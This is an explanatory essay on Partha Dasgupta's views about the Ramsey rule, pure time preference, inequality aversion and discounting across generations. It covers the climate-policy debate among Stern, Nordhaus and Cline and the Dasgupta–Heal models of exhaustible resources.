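# Partha Dasgupta on the Ramsey rule, pure time preference and fairness between generations

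## What does the Ramsey rule say, and what exactly is being discounted?

Partha Dasgupta (born 1942) is a Cambridge economist who writes on poverty, natural resources and what people alive today owe to future generations. He wrote *The Economics of Biodiversity*, a review he delivered to the British Treasury in 2021. His Cambridge chair is named after Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician who died at 26, and much of Dasgupta's work on future generations builds on a single paper by Ramsey.

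In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. A nation that saves more consumes less today and owns more capital later, so any answer has to weigh people at one date against people at another. Few economists took the question up at first. Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), attributes this to the Great Depression, when factories stood idle and Ramsey's assumption of full employment did not hold. Interest came after the Second World War, when economists turned to the long-run development of newly independent countries.

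### Ramsey's model

The economy has one good. People can consume it or keep it as capital, and capital does not wear out. Output depends only on the stock of capital, K, and whatever people do not consume adds to that stock:

dK/dt = F(K) − C

Here F(K) is output and C is consumption, both per year. More capital always yields more output, though each further unit may add less than the one before. The extra output from one more unit is the return on investment, r. Ramsey takes the size of the population as given, ignores differences between people alive at the same time, and leaves out inventions that do not come from accumulating capital. He also let people choose how hard to work, but Dasgupta drops this because it adds nothing of substance. Wellbeing at a given date, U, depends on consumption at that date. It rises with consumption, but each extra unit adds less, so an extra bowl of rice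 does more for a hungry person than for a full one.

Ramsey's aim, like that of the classical utilitarians, is to make total wellbeing over all time as large as possible. He sets no end date. A planner who stopped the calculation at year T would still have to think about later years to decide how much capital to leave in case the world goes on. But an endless sum may be infinite, which leaves nothing to maximise. Ramsey avoids this problem by assuming that wellbeing has a ceiling, which he calls Bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it.

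John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a quick way to the answer. Suppose the nation saves z pounds this year. If it saved one pound less, it would need an extra 1/z of a year to build up the same capital, which would delay its whole approach to Bliss by that much. The wellbeing lost through the delay is 1/z times the gap between Bliss and present wellbeing. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the wellbeing that somebody gets from spending the pound. Ramsey announced this rule on his first page. Keynes's shortcut fails if the planner gives future wellbeing less weight than present wellbeing, so for that case Ramsey used a more general set of equations. Economists now use "the Ramsey rule" to mean a rewritten form of one of those equations, not the rule on his first page.

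### Discounting wellbeing and discounting consumption

Ramsey thought it wrong to give future wellbeing less weight, but he worked out what would follow from doing so. Write δ for the yearly rate at which a planner marks down wellbeing merely because it comes later, which economists call the rate of pure time preference. The planner then maximises

V = ∫ U(C(t)) e^(−δt) dt

and δ = 0 gives back the plain sum. In Ramsey's own illustration δ is about ¾ per cent a year, at which wellbeing today counts for about twice as much as the same wellbeing a century later.

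The consumption discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the planner marks down an extra unit of future *consumption*. Ramsey insisted on distinguishing it from the discount rate for wellbeing. Someone who can lend at 5% a year must value £1 now and £1.05 next year equally, since they can swap one for the other. But their discount rate for wellbeing may be very different, because the wellbeing they get from an extra pound depends on how much they are spending.

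A planner with δ = 0 cares about people fifty years from now as much as about people today. If those later people will be twice as rich, the planner still has a reason to give an extra sack of grain to people today, who need it more. The strength of that reason depends on inequality aversion, η, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. A person twice as rich gets half as much from the extra unit if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2. The consumption discount rate, ρ, can therefore be well above zero even when the planner gives every generation equal weight.

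### Deriving the rule

In *Discounting climate change*, Dasgupta (2008) defines ρ relative to a forecast of consumption in each year. If people consume one unit less than forecast this year, people next year must receive 1 + ρ units more than forecast to keep V unchanged.

The loss this year is U′(C₀), the wellbeing that the last unit of consumption brings. Next year each extra unit brings U′(C₁), which the planner divides by 1 + δ because it arrives a year later. The swap leaves V unchanged when

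U′(C₀) = (1 + ρ) U′(C₁) / (1 + δ)

If η is the same at every level of consumption, U′(C) is proportional to C^(−η). With consumption growing at rate g, the ratio of U′(C₀) to U′(C₁) is then (1 + g)^η, and

1 + ρ = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

For small rates this is very nearly

ρ = δ + ηg

and the match becomes exact as the two dates move together. As a check, let consumption be 100 this year and 102 next year, with δ = 0 and η = 2. A unit next year is worth (100/102)², or about 0.961 of a unit now, so it takes 1.0404 units to make up for the one given up. That puts ρ at 4.04%, against 4% from the short formula.

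Up to this point the forecast could describe a badly run economy. Suppose now that it describes the best possible plan. Capital turns one unit saved this year into 1 + r units next year. If r were above ρ, people could give up a unit and get back more than enough to make up for it, which would raise V, and the plan could not have been the best. If r were below ρ, they would do better to consume a unit more now and a little less later. Neither change helps only when the two rates are equal. Each change also narrows the gap that prompted it: more saving this year tilts consumption toward later years, which raises g and therefore ρ. Hence the Ramsey rule, which a best plan satisfies at every date:

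δ + ηg = r

Ramsey stated the rule in terms of marginal utility, which must fall at the rate r, or at r − δ if the planner discounts wellbeing at the rate δ. Since marginal utility falls at the rate ηg, this is equivalent to r = δ + ηg.

The rule fixes how fast consumption should grow, but not the level at which it should start. With r = 5%, δ = 0 and η = 2, consumption should grow by 2.5% a year, but it grows at that rate under infinitely many plans. A nation could throw away part of its capital and then follow the rule with the rest. Dasgupta explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a planner needs a further condition on the long-run value of capital, which excludes plans that accumulate capital to no purpose.

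### Why ρ is neither an ethical starting point nor a market rate

In ρ = δ + ηg, δ and η are ethical judgements and g is a forecast of growth. Dasgupta objects that people often discuss "the" discount rate as if they could choose ρ directly. Anyone who proposes a rate of 4% for the next three centuries is also assuming a growth rate for that period. If growth will fall from 2% a year to zero, then with δ = 0 and η = 2 the right ρ also falls from 4% to zero, without any special favour to later generations. In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman published a survey in which 2,160 economists each gave a single best rate for long-run environmental projects. Dasgupta did not send in a number, because a constant ρ over such a long period requires constant growth, and he saw no reason to assume it.

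Market returns are an unreliable guide to ρ. It equals r, the rate of return on investment, only along the best plan. In an economy that saves too little, consumption grows too slowly and ρ lies below r. Market returns are also private returns, which leave out harm to third parties. Dasgupta argues that, for all anyone knows, investment in energy-intensive industry already has a negative return for society as a whole, while the investors, who do not pay for the damage to the climate, earn a positive one.

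The usual argument for discounting at r is that it would be strange to approve a project that earns 3% when the same money could earn 5% elsewhere. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, resolves most of this puzzle by separating two comparisons. If r is 5%, growth is 1.3%, δ = 0 and η = 2, then ρ is 2.6%, and the 3% project is better than consuming the money now but worse than putting it into the 5% investment. Dasgupta accounts for both comparisons by discounting at ρ and charging the project a higher price for the capital it uses, since that capital would otherwise have gone on producing consumption indefinitely. In his simplest model, where output is proportional to capital, a unit of capital is worth about 2.7 units of consumption at these figures, so a project must produce benefits worth at least that much for each unit it uses.

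Governments use the formula too. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, British officials discount the costs and benefits of public projects at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and at declining rates after that. The Treasury sets the rate using the Ramsey formula with one added term, according to the *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*.

### Three economists on climate change

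Dasgupta wrote his 2008 paper to explain why three economists disagreed about how quickly to cut carbon emissions. William Cline, in a 1992 book, and Nicholas Stern, in a 2006 review for the British government, called for strong and immediate cuts. William Nordhaus, in a 1994 book, recommended starting gently and tightening over the decades. Yet all three expected the world economy to keep growing. Dasgupta combines Stern's forecast of 1.3% annual growth in consumption per person with each author's choice of δ and η. The last column below applies the resulting discount rates to a loss of $1 million a hundred years from now.

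| | δ | η | ηg | ρ | Value today of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95% | 1.95% | about $145,000 |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% | about $15,000 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $249,000 |

(The paper prints 2.05% for Cline, apparently a slip, since 1.5 × 1.3 is 1.95.)

The loss weighs about 17 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. They use the same η and growth forecast, so the whole difference comes from δ. Nordhaus later ran his own climate model with Stern's values and confirmed that the results depend heavily on these parameters. Cline does not discount wellbeing at all, but he still discounts future consumption faster than Stern does, because he is more averse to inequality and expects later people to be richer. Stern does not discount wellbeing just because it comes later either. Greaves points out that Stern's 0.1% represents the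 chance that humanity dies out.

Dasgupta favours a δ of about zero and an η of 2 to 3, or perhaps higher. At 1.3% growth, that range gives a ρ of 2.6% to 3.9%, the upper end of which is close to Nordhaus's 4.3%. The two positions might seem nearly the same if judged by ρ alone.

### When consumption falls

The consumption discount rate, ρ, can be negative when consumption is expected to fall. If δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the formula gives ρ = 0 + 2 × (−1%) = −2%. A negative rate means that an extra unit of consumption is worth more later than now, because the people who get it will be poorer. If the decline lasts thirty years, a unit lost at the end of it counts as much as about 1.8 units lost today.

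American friends of Dasgupta find such examples unrealistic. He replies that consumption fell in several sub-Saharan African countries between 1970 and 2000, and asks what discount rate an official there should have used in 1970, given a roughly correct forecast. He expects the point to matter again for people in the tropics, who are already poor and stand to lose most from climate change.

A high δ favours poorer people only when consumption is growing. In that case, raising either δ or η raises ρ and favours the present, which is the poorer side, so some economists have read a high δ as a sign of concern for equality. When consumption falls, a higher δ still raises ρ, but this now favours the richer people alive today, while a higher η lowers ρ in favour of the poorer people to come. At −1% growth, a planner with δ = 0 and η = 3 gets a ρ of −3%. Nordhaus's values, δ = 3% and η = 1, give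 a ρ of 2%, so a loss to poorer descendants still counts for less than the same loss today.

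## Is it wrong to count future wellbeing for less because it comes later?

A yearly markdown on wellbeing compounds, so small differences in δ become enormous over centuries. Under Ramsey's weighting, e^(−δt), wellbeing at a later date has the following weight relative to the same wellbeing today:

| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 2% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
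| 500 | 0.61 | about 1/22,000 | about 1/3,300,000 |

According to Dasgupta, economists routinely discount future wellbeing by 2% a year, and at that rate the next generation counts half as much as people alive today. A planner using this rate would rather spare one person a day of pain now than spare 20,000 people the same pain five centuries later.

### The case for equal weight

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher whose utilitarianism Ramsey followed, held that the date at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness". He allowed one exception, for uncertainty, because an act's effects on posterity are less certain and the people affected may never exist. Ramsey called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. The economist Roy Harrod considered it a polite name for "rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".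 Dasgupta, who cites these views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarks that to some economists they read like a Sunday pronouncement.

In his 2008 paper, Dasgupta points out that Ramsey's sentence expresses a belief without arguing for it. He refers readers to the philosopher John Broome for the arguments, and he finds the philosophers' case "hard to rebut".

*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) makes the case against discounting future wellbeing by comparing two lives that differ only in date of birth. The term ηg already accounts for the possibility that later people will be richer, and a planner can use a probability to allow for the chance that they never exist. With those differences set aside, a positive δ penalises people simply for being born later. The comparison is persuasive, but it works by shifting the burden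 of proof. Someone can consistently believe that closeness in time creates special obligations, as kinship does, but they owe an explanation of why a date should matter in that way.

Individual impatience does not justify a government in discounting future wellbeing, because an impatient person bears the loss herself, while the government imposes it on other people. Ramsey sounded impatient himself in private. In February 1925 he told the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, that the world would eventually cool and everything die, but that the "present value at compound interest is almost nothing". In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) considers whether Ramsey later changed his mind or merely presented a more respectable view for a journal. He prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey gave the Apostles his personal discount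 rate and wrote in 1928 about the rate for public decisions.

Dasgupta had made a similar distinction in 2008. He observed that Ramsey's formula does not include a self that lasts through time, so it treats one woman's wellbeing in two different years like the wellbeing of two different women. He was then working on a model in which people may discount their own later years as they like, but must give each child's lifetime wellbeing as much weight as their own.

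### Endless totals

Part of the case against δ = 0 is mathematical. Besides the problem of infinite totals, which led Ramsey to Bliss, there may be no best plan even when the totals are finite. David Gale, a mathematician, gave the example of a cake that never spoils and never grows. Each extra slice does a person less good than the one before, so it is always better to share the cake among more generations. Suppose wellbeing is the square root of the number of slices eaten. A hundred slices shared equally among 100 generations produce a total of 100, and the same slices shared among 400 generations produce 200. But dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations would give everybody nothing, which is the worst plan.

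Measuring shortfalls from Bliss works only if capital is productive enough for wellbeing to approach that ceiling quickly. Otherwise, as the Indian economist Sukhamoy Chakravarty observed in 1962, the total shortfall may be infinite too.

In 1965 Tjalling Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker separated the search for a best plan from the question of whether totals are finite. Under von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, plan A is at least as good as plan B if there is some date T after which A's running total of wellbeing never falls below B's:

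∫₀ᵗ U(C_A(s)) ds ≥ ∫₀ᵗ U(C_B(s)) ds, for all t ≥ T

A plan is optimal if it passes this test against every other feasible plan. The criterion gives equal weight to wellbeing in every year and never needs an infinite total, but it cannot rank every pair of plans. For example, if one plan yields wellbeing of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and another yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, with both patterns continuing forever, the running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The plan with the higher total changes every year, so neither overtakes the other for good. The criterion also finds no optimal plan for Gale's cake, because for every way of eating the cake, some more even way is better.

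Koopmans and Peter Diamond found a deeper difficulty. No numerical score for endless streams of wellbeing can treat all generations equally and also meet two mild conditions. Continuity requires streams that differ only slightly to get similar scores. Sensitivity requires the score to rise whenever some generation gains and none loses. Diamond credited the proof to Menahem Yaari.

A simple version of the argument starts with a stream in which every generation has zero wellbeing. If the first generation gets one unit, sensitivity requires the score to rise. Equal treatment requires the same higher score if the unit goes to the hundredth or millionth generation instead. But the later that generation lives, the longer the stream matches the all-zero stream. If a longer match makes the two streams more alike, continuity requires the score to fall back towards its original value, which contradicts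 equal treatment. A critic could object that this measure of likeness already gives the distant future less weight. The impossibility also holds under stricter measures, though the proof is longer.

Koopmans then showed that two more conditions lead to the discounted sum V, with a constant positive δ. The first is that every generation must rank the possible futures in the same way, and the second is that the trade-off between two generations must not depend on how well the others live. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern welfare economics, called Koopmans's work a "crushing answer" to the idea of zero discounting.

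Dasgupta is less impressed by the axioms, which require some discounting but leave the amount open. They are consistent with what he calls "very, very low values of δ". A δ of one in a million a year would satisfy them and still give people 500 years from now 99.95% of full weight. He adds that a world certain to last for ever is a mathematical artefact. The theorems therefore exclude a δ of exactly zero in an endless world, but they do not support a δ of 2%. They were probably not meant for this debate either. As Chichilnisky and colleagues report, Koopmans began with the choices of a single consumer, and Diamond later told Stern that nobody should use such results to decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

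### Capital already favours later generations

Dasgupta also worries that a planner who sets δ = 0, giving everyone equal weight, will keep asking poorer early generations to save for richer later ones. This worry doesn't depend on an infinite future. It arises because capital is productive, so people can turn a sacrifice today into a larger gain later, and nobody can send anything back. At a return of 5% a year, one unit saved now becomes about 5.5 units after 35 years. A positive δ would tend to reduce the saving asked of early generations.

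In the encyclopedia entry, Dasgupta sets the worry about capital beside the opposite worry, that a planner who discounts wellbeing may recommend high consumption now even if people in the distant future will live in extreme poverty. This happens in his 1974 model with the economist Geoffrey Heal, in which production needs an exhaustible resource. Which danger is more serious depends on how δ compares with the long-run productivity of capital.

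In 2008 Dasgupta proposed correcting the bias toward later generations by raising η and leaving δ near zero. In a growing economy, raising either one reduces saving and evens out consumption. But raising η does this because later people are richer, which is the actual reason for wanting to shift consumption toward the present, whereas raising δ gives people's wellbeing less weight because they are born later, which is itself unfair.

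### Has Dasgupta changed his mind?

In *Accounting for well-being*, a comment on the Stern Review written soon after it came out, Dasgupta (2006) agreed that the trade-off between present and future wellbeing should be roughly one to one. He had "little problem" with a pure time preference rate (δ) of 0.1%. Two years later he wrote that, leaving uncertainty aside, he did not know how to justify a δ much above zero.

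He is more guarded in the encyclopedia entry, which he published in 2019 and revised in 2023. He warns that deciding in advance whether to discount wellbeing "could be a self-defeating move", because nobody can know beforehand what problems an ethical principle will run into. Following Koopmans, he recommends trying out different ethical assumptions in a range of plausible economies, looking at how each distributes wellbeing between generations, and only then arguing about policy.

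Dasgupta had already tested ethical assumptions by their results in the 2008 paper, where he linked the method to John Rawls's "reflective equilibria". But there he varied η and kept δ near zero, whereas in the encyclopedia entry he is open to revising δ as well. In a simple model, Stern's values imply that people should save almost their entire income. Dasgupta blamed this on η = 1 in 2008, but in the entry he uses nearly the same calculation to illustrate Koopmans's warning that it is foolish to assume a δ at or near zero without checking the consequences. His earlier explanation looks better, since Cline's values, with a δ of zero but a higher η, lead to a saving rate that Dasgupta himself considers "not beyond belief".

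Chapter 10 of *The Economics of Biodiversity* covers much of the same ground and includes a section called "Intuitionism and Pragmatism". Dasgupta (2024) opens the book edition's version of the chapter, *Well-Being Across the Generations*, by considering the suggestion that society could leave such questions to individuals in the market, which he says is not outlandish. The online notes *Cost Benefit Analysis* give a hostile account of the 2021 review. According to them, he acknowledges the major ethical objections to discounting but still chooses a positive rate because well-chosen investments earn positive returns. That resembles his argument about productive capital in the encyclopedia, except that here he apparently uses it to choose a rate. However, the critic calls this rate a "social discount rate", a term economists often use for ρ, which can be positive when δ is zero. Dasgupta seems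 to have become less willing to fix δ near zero in advance, but he is still far from endorsing Nordhaus's 3%.

### The chance that nobody will be there

A planner who cares equally about everybody can still have a reason to give later wellbeing less weight, namely that the people in question may never live. This was Sidgwick's exception. Suppose humanity faces a constant extinction hazard, h: the chance each year that it ends, given that it has survived so far. The chance that humanity still exists after t years is e^(−ht), so the expected total of wellbeing is

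∫ U(C(t)) e^(−ht) dt

This is Ramsey's discounted formula with the hazard rate h in place of δ. The planner can act as if extinction were impossible and discount wellbeing at rate h. Dasgupta credits this result to a 1965 paper by Yaari.

On this reading δ is an estimate of a risk, and people can dispute it like any other estimate. A δ of 0.1% implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the next hundred years. A δ of 2% implies a chance of about 14%, so anyone who defends 2% on these grounds alone must be very pessimistic. If the hazard changes over time, so does the discount rate. Dasgupta thinks the assumption of a constant hazard "very questionable", but he sees no scientifically reasonable way to specify a rising one.

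The risk of extinction also solves a problem with an older idea about fairness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging a society as a rational person would if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. Across generations, this person would not know when they were going to live. But infinitely many generations can't all be equally likely, because the probabilities must add up to one, and equal probabilities would add up to more than one if they were positive and to zero if they were zero.

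Dasgupta and Heal combined Harsanyi's idea with Yaari's in "Measurability, Comparability and the Aggregation of Intergenerational Welfares", chapter 9 of *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979). They begin by noting that an efficient market may still distribute welfare badly, because the outcome depends on what people own at the start. If society faces a constant hazard of extinction, the person behind the veil of ignorance maximises the discounted sum of welfare, with δ equal to the hazard rate. The discount reflects only the chance that a generation will not exist. If this person also dislikes risk, they give extra weight to badly-off generations.

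Chichilnisky and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer Koopmans. They assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and that there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. The expected total of wellbeing is then finite, and a planner can maximise it while giving equal weight to everyone who ever exists. Koopmans's result does not rule this out, because it concerns a ranking of all conceivable endless streams, and these assumptions exclude many of them. The assumption about numbers fails if the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the population grows by 0.2% a year for ever, because the expected number of people is then infinite. If the population levels off, any constant risk of extinction, however small, keeps the expected number finite.

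Graciela Chichilnisky criticizes discounting rules of this kind as a "dictatorship of the present". Once such a rule ranks one plan above another, no change that affects only sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. This is less troubling when the reason for discounting is that those generations will probably never exist than when it is mere impatience.

### May a generation favour itself?

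In 1999, Arrow proposed instead that each generation give equal weight to all the generations after it, but more weight to itself. If each generation counts itself double, people alive today care equally about their children's generation and their grandchildren's, and want their children to save accordingly. When the children's turn comes, they count themselves double and save less than their parents had planned. A constant δ avoids this conflict, because each later generation agrees with the plan it inherits.

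Dasgupta accepts that people may favour themselves in their private choices, but not that governments may. He wants the formula to discourage officials from letting personal interests influence their judgement, and he notes that climate change is a shared-resource problem. His reply is convincing if a government is a trustee for everyone its decisions affect. Someone who thinks a government acts for the people who elected it has less reason to accept this reply.

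Dasgupta gives those voters a say as well, because he sees only "a fine dividing line between ethical thinking and authoritarian impulses". If a citizen hears his case for a δ near zero and is unconvinced, her view should count as much as his, and economists should work out what follows from higher values too. Nordhaus goes further and infers δ from market behaviour. Dasgupta's position is in tension with the answer to Arrow. The people with most at stake are not yet born and cannot vote, and a voter may well want a higher δ because she puts her own generation first. Her preference then affects policy through the ballot box, even though officials are not permitted to act on it themselves.

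### People who might never exist

Ramsey took the future population as given. The philosopher Derek Parfit later used the term "Same Numbers Choices" for decisions where the same number of people will live whatever anyone decides. But many policies affect how many people there will be, and Broome argues in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that governments should not ignore this.

Setting δ to zero does not settle how to compare populations of different sizes. Ten billion people with wellbeing of 6 each have a total of 60 billion, and twenty billion with wellbeing of 4 each have a total of 80 billion, so a classical utilitarian prefers the larger population even though its members are worse off. Dasgupta's *On the Concept of Optimum Population* (1969) used classical utilitarianism to study population and saving together. Chichilnisky and colleagues also favour the total, arguing that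 someone behind the veil of ignorance who might not exist has a better chance of existing in a larger population. By *Time and the Generations* (2019), Dasgupta had moved away from the plain total. There he lets living people give less weight to those who might never exist than to one another, because the existence of those possible people is optional, not because they would live later.

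## What happens to distant generations when production needs a resource that runs out?

In Ramsey's model people can accumulate capital for ever, and more capital always means more output. An economy that runs on oil is more constrained, because the total amount of oil is fixed. In the model Dasgupta and Heal studied in their 1974 paper and 1979 book, even a small δ can lead a planner to leave people in the far future with almost nothing, although the economy could have supported every generation.

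### A stock that people can only eat

Gale's cake is the simplest example. A slice saved earns nothing, so r = 0 and the Ramsey rule becomes δ + ηg = 0, or

g = −δ/η

With δ = 2% and η = 2, consumption falls by 1% a year. People at the start eat about 1% of the cake each year, people a century later eat 37% as much as they did, and people 500 years later eat less than 1% as much. A lower δ spreads the cake more evenly but also reduces initial consumption, because under the best plan people start by eating a share δ/η of the cake each year. This share approaches zero as δ does, and Gale pointed out that there is no best plan when δ = 0.

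### Capital and a resource together

Dasgupta and Heal's economy makes its output from capital, K, and a flow of the resource, R, which people draw from a stock, S:

dK/dt = F(K, R) − C

dS/dt = −R

Population is constant, and the basic model has no technical progress. The planner now chooses how much to save and how fast to extract the resource. The Ramsey rule still governs saving. The rule for extraction is that the resource left in the ground must earn the same return as capital.

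Suppose an extra barrel of oil would add 10 units to output this year or 10.3 units next year, and capital returns 5%. If people extract the barrel now and invest the 10 units, they have 10.5 next year, so they should not wait. Extracting more now leaves less for next year, which makes next year's barrel more valuable, and the gap closes. Writing F_R for the extra output from one more unit of the resource, the condition is

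(dF_R/dt) / F_R = r

Economists call this the Hotelling rule, after Harold Hotelling, who published a theory of mining in 1931. It rules out waste and contains neither δ nor η. A well-functioning market can satisfy it and still treat later generations badly. *The Theory of Exhaustible Resources* (Sinn 1981), a review of the 1979 book, cites the book's argument that even an ideal market provides for later generations only as far as living people care about their heirs.

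### How easily can capital replace the resource?

Dasgupta and Heal point out in *Production with Exhaustible Resources*, chapter 7 of their book, that the world is full of exhaustible materials that nobody worries about. A resource that runs out is a problem only if it is essential for producing what people consume. Whether it is essential depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace it. The elasticity is the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of capital to resource when the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital.

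When the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is above one, capital can produce output without the resource, so running out is a loss but not a catastrophe. If these are the only two inputs, the return on capital stays above some positive level however little of the resource remains. A planner whose rate of pure time preference, δ, is below that level chooses growth for ever.

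Distant generations fare much worse when the elasticity is below one. Take the production function F = KR/(K + R), which has an elasticity of one half. However much capital people build, a barrel of oil never yields more than one unit of output, so a stock of 1,000 barrels can never yield more than 1,000 units in total. In *Sustainable Development, the Hartwick Rule and Optimal Growth*, Hamilton (1995) credits Dasgupta and Heal's chapter 7 with the general argument that output per unit of the resource has a ceiling, so total output over all time does too, and no positive level of consumption can last for ever. Setting δ to zero does not help, because then no plan is best, as with the cake.

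When the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is exactly one, production is impossible without the resource, but output per unit of it can rise without limit. This is the Cobb–Douglas case, F = K^α R^(1−α), where α measures the importance of capital. If α = 0.6, an economy that halves its resource use can keep output constant with 59% more capital, and the same is true of every further halving.

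### Physical limits

A small difference in the elasticity therefore determines whether people in the distant future can live decently. Measuring the elasticity in today's economy does not show which outcome to expect, because the outcome depends on its value when resource use is close to zero, and no modern economy has used so little.

According to Sinn, Dasgupta and Heal argued from elementary thermodynamics that the elasticity may be below one. For example, melting a ton of steel takes a minimum amount of energy, which a better furnace can approach but never go below. Murray Kemp and Ngo Van Long defended an elasticity of one in a book that Sinn reviewed alongside Dasgupta and Heal's. They relied on the Inada conditions, standard mathematical assumptions under which a very scarce input becomes extremely productive. Sinn was unconvinced: "I do not see how Inada can withstand thermodynamics."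 Lawn (2003), in *Revisiting the natural capital/human-made capital substitutability debate*, later built the laws of thermodynamics into a production function and obtained an elasticity below one that moved closer to zero as people added capital to make up for lost resources.

Sinn is right that a mathematically convenient assumption doesn't answer a physical objection. But physics limits how many tons of steel people can make from a given amount of energy, and the value of output can also rise through better design or medical knowledge. The physical limit also applies to energy in general, whereas a particular fuel may have a replacement. Dasgupta and Heal deliberately leave solar power out of their basic model because it is practically inexhaustible. As Sinn notes, if the elasticity is below one and no replacement exists, a resource-using economy needs technical progress to survive.

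### When survival is possible but the planner discounts

The Cobb–Douglas case is the most informative about δ, because the planner's ethics can determine whether distant generations prosper. Suppose people want to keep output constant while capital grows by the same amount every year. With α = 0.6, quadrupling capital cuts the amount of the resource they need each year to one eighth, a fast enough decline for a finite stock to last forever. With α = 0.4, quadrupling capital still leaves them needing about 40% of the original flow, and the total they need over time grows without limit. The dividing line is α = ½, above which constant or even growing consumption is possible.

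The economist John Hartwick found that an economy can keep consumption constant by investing exactly what the resource earns. In the Cobb–Douglas case, this investment is a fixed share of output, 1 − α, or 40% when α = 0.6.

A planner who discounts wellbeing does not choose this. As the resource dwindles, each machine has less of it to work with, and the return on capital falls. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the Hotelling rule determines how fast:

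1/r(t) = 1/r₀ + [(1 − α)/α] t

where r₀ is the return at the start. By the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at the rate (r − δ)/η. It rises as long as r is above δ, peaks when they are equal, and then declines towards zero. Since r itself falls towards zero, it eventually drops below any positive δ, however small. Setting r = δ gives the date of the peak:

t = [α/(1 − α)] (1/δ − 1/r₀)

With α = 0.6 and r₀ = 5%, the peak comes after 45 years if δ = 2%, and after 1,470 years if δ = 0.1%. These dates are illustrative calculations from the two rules, not figures from Dasgupta and Heal. They hold r₀ fixed, although the plan's initial rate of extraction determines it. The choice of r₀ matters proportionally more at the higher δ. Lowering r₀ to 2.5% moves the peak from 45 years to 15 at δ = 2%, and from 1,470 years to 1,440 at δ = 0.1%.

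Long after the peak, consumption falls at a rate close to δ/η, as it does with the cake. The people living then are poor because their ancestors used up the resource and saved too little, although the economy could have supported them.

### The same economy without discounting

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dasgupta contrasts the 1974 result with one he credits to Robert Solow, an American economist who also published on the problem that year. If the planner does not discount wellbeing, consumption grows without limit. Solow's paper is better known for a different exercise, in which he looked for the highest level of consumption that every generation could have. Hamilton takes the undiscounted case from chapter 10 of the 1979 book, along with an important qualification. A best plan exists only if inequality aversion is high enough:

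η > α/(2α − 1)

The condition ensures that people get richer fast enough, relative to how quickly extra consumption loses its value, for the total shortfall from Bliss to be finite. With α = 0.6, η must be above 3, so Dasgupta's preferred range of 2 to 3 is too low, though he allows for higher values. With α = 0.7, η need only be above 1.75.

The table uses η = 4, with α = 0.6 and r₀ = 5% as before. It gives consumption in each plan as a multiple of that plan's starting level. Because the starting levels differ, the columns show how consumption changes over time within each plan, but not whether a given generation is better off under one plan than another.

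| Years from now | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1% | δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 500 | 2.94 | 2.59 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.77 | 2.93 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 8.84 | 0.73 | practically 0 |

For the first few centuries, a δ of 0.1% is close to no discounting. At 2%, people 500 years later consume a quarter as much as people did at the start.

To achieve the growth in the δ = 0 column, the planner saves a constant share of output, (1 − α) + α/η. That share is 55% here, compared with the 40% that would keep consumption constant.

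Raising inequality aversion, η, is not a substitute for lowering δ. The formula for when consumption peaks does not include η, so for a given r₀ a higher η makes both the rise and the fall gentler without changing when the fall begins. A planner who kept δ at 2% and relied on a high η would still let consumption fall towards zero, though more slowly. This supports Dasgupta's decision in 2008 to keep δ near zero and express concern for equality through η.

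### Technical progress

The claim that any positive δ ends in poverty depends on the return to capital falling to zero, which technical progress can prevent. If inventions raise the output from given amounts of capital and resource by 1% a year, the return in the Cobb–Douglas case settles at 1%/(1 − α), or 2.5% when α = 0.6. A planner with a δ of 2% then chooses consumption that grows in the long run, while one with Nordhaus's 3% still chooses decline. The outcome depends on whether δ is above or below the long-run return on capital, and nobody knows what that return will be centuries from now. A planner with a very low δ is much less likely to choose decline by mistake.

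### A substitute that may arrive at any time

Technical progress can also come as a single breakthrough, such as cheap fusion power, that makes the resource unnecessary. Dasgupta and Heal examined this case in the second section of their 1974 paper, where the planner does not know when the substitute will arrive.

Suppose a substitute for the resource has a chance h of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived yet, and that its arrival makes the old capital and the remaining resource worthless. Nothing the planner does can then affect life after the substitute arrives, so the planner adds h to δ, just as with the extinction hazard. A planner with δ = 0 and h = 1% plans as if δ were 1% and no substitute would ever come. With α = 0.6 and r₀ = 5%, consumption peaks after 120 years if the substitute has not arrived by then. The probability that it has not is about 30%.

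The result changes if capital is just as valuable after the breakthrough as before. The planner then has no reason to save less, but a barrel left in the ground may still become worthless. Its value must rise at r + h instead of r to make waiting worthwhile, so the planner extracts more of the resource early.

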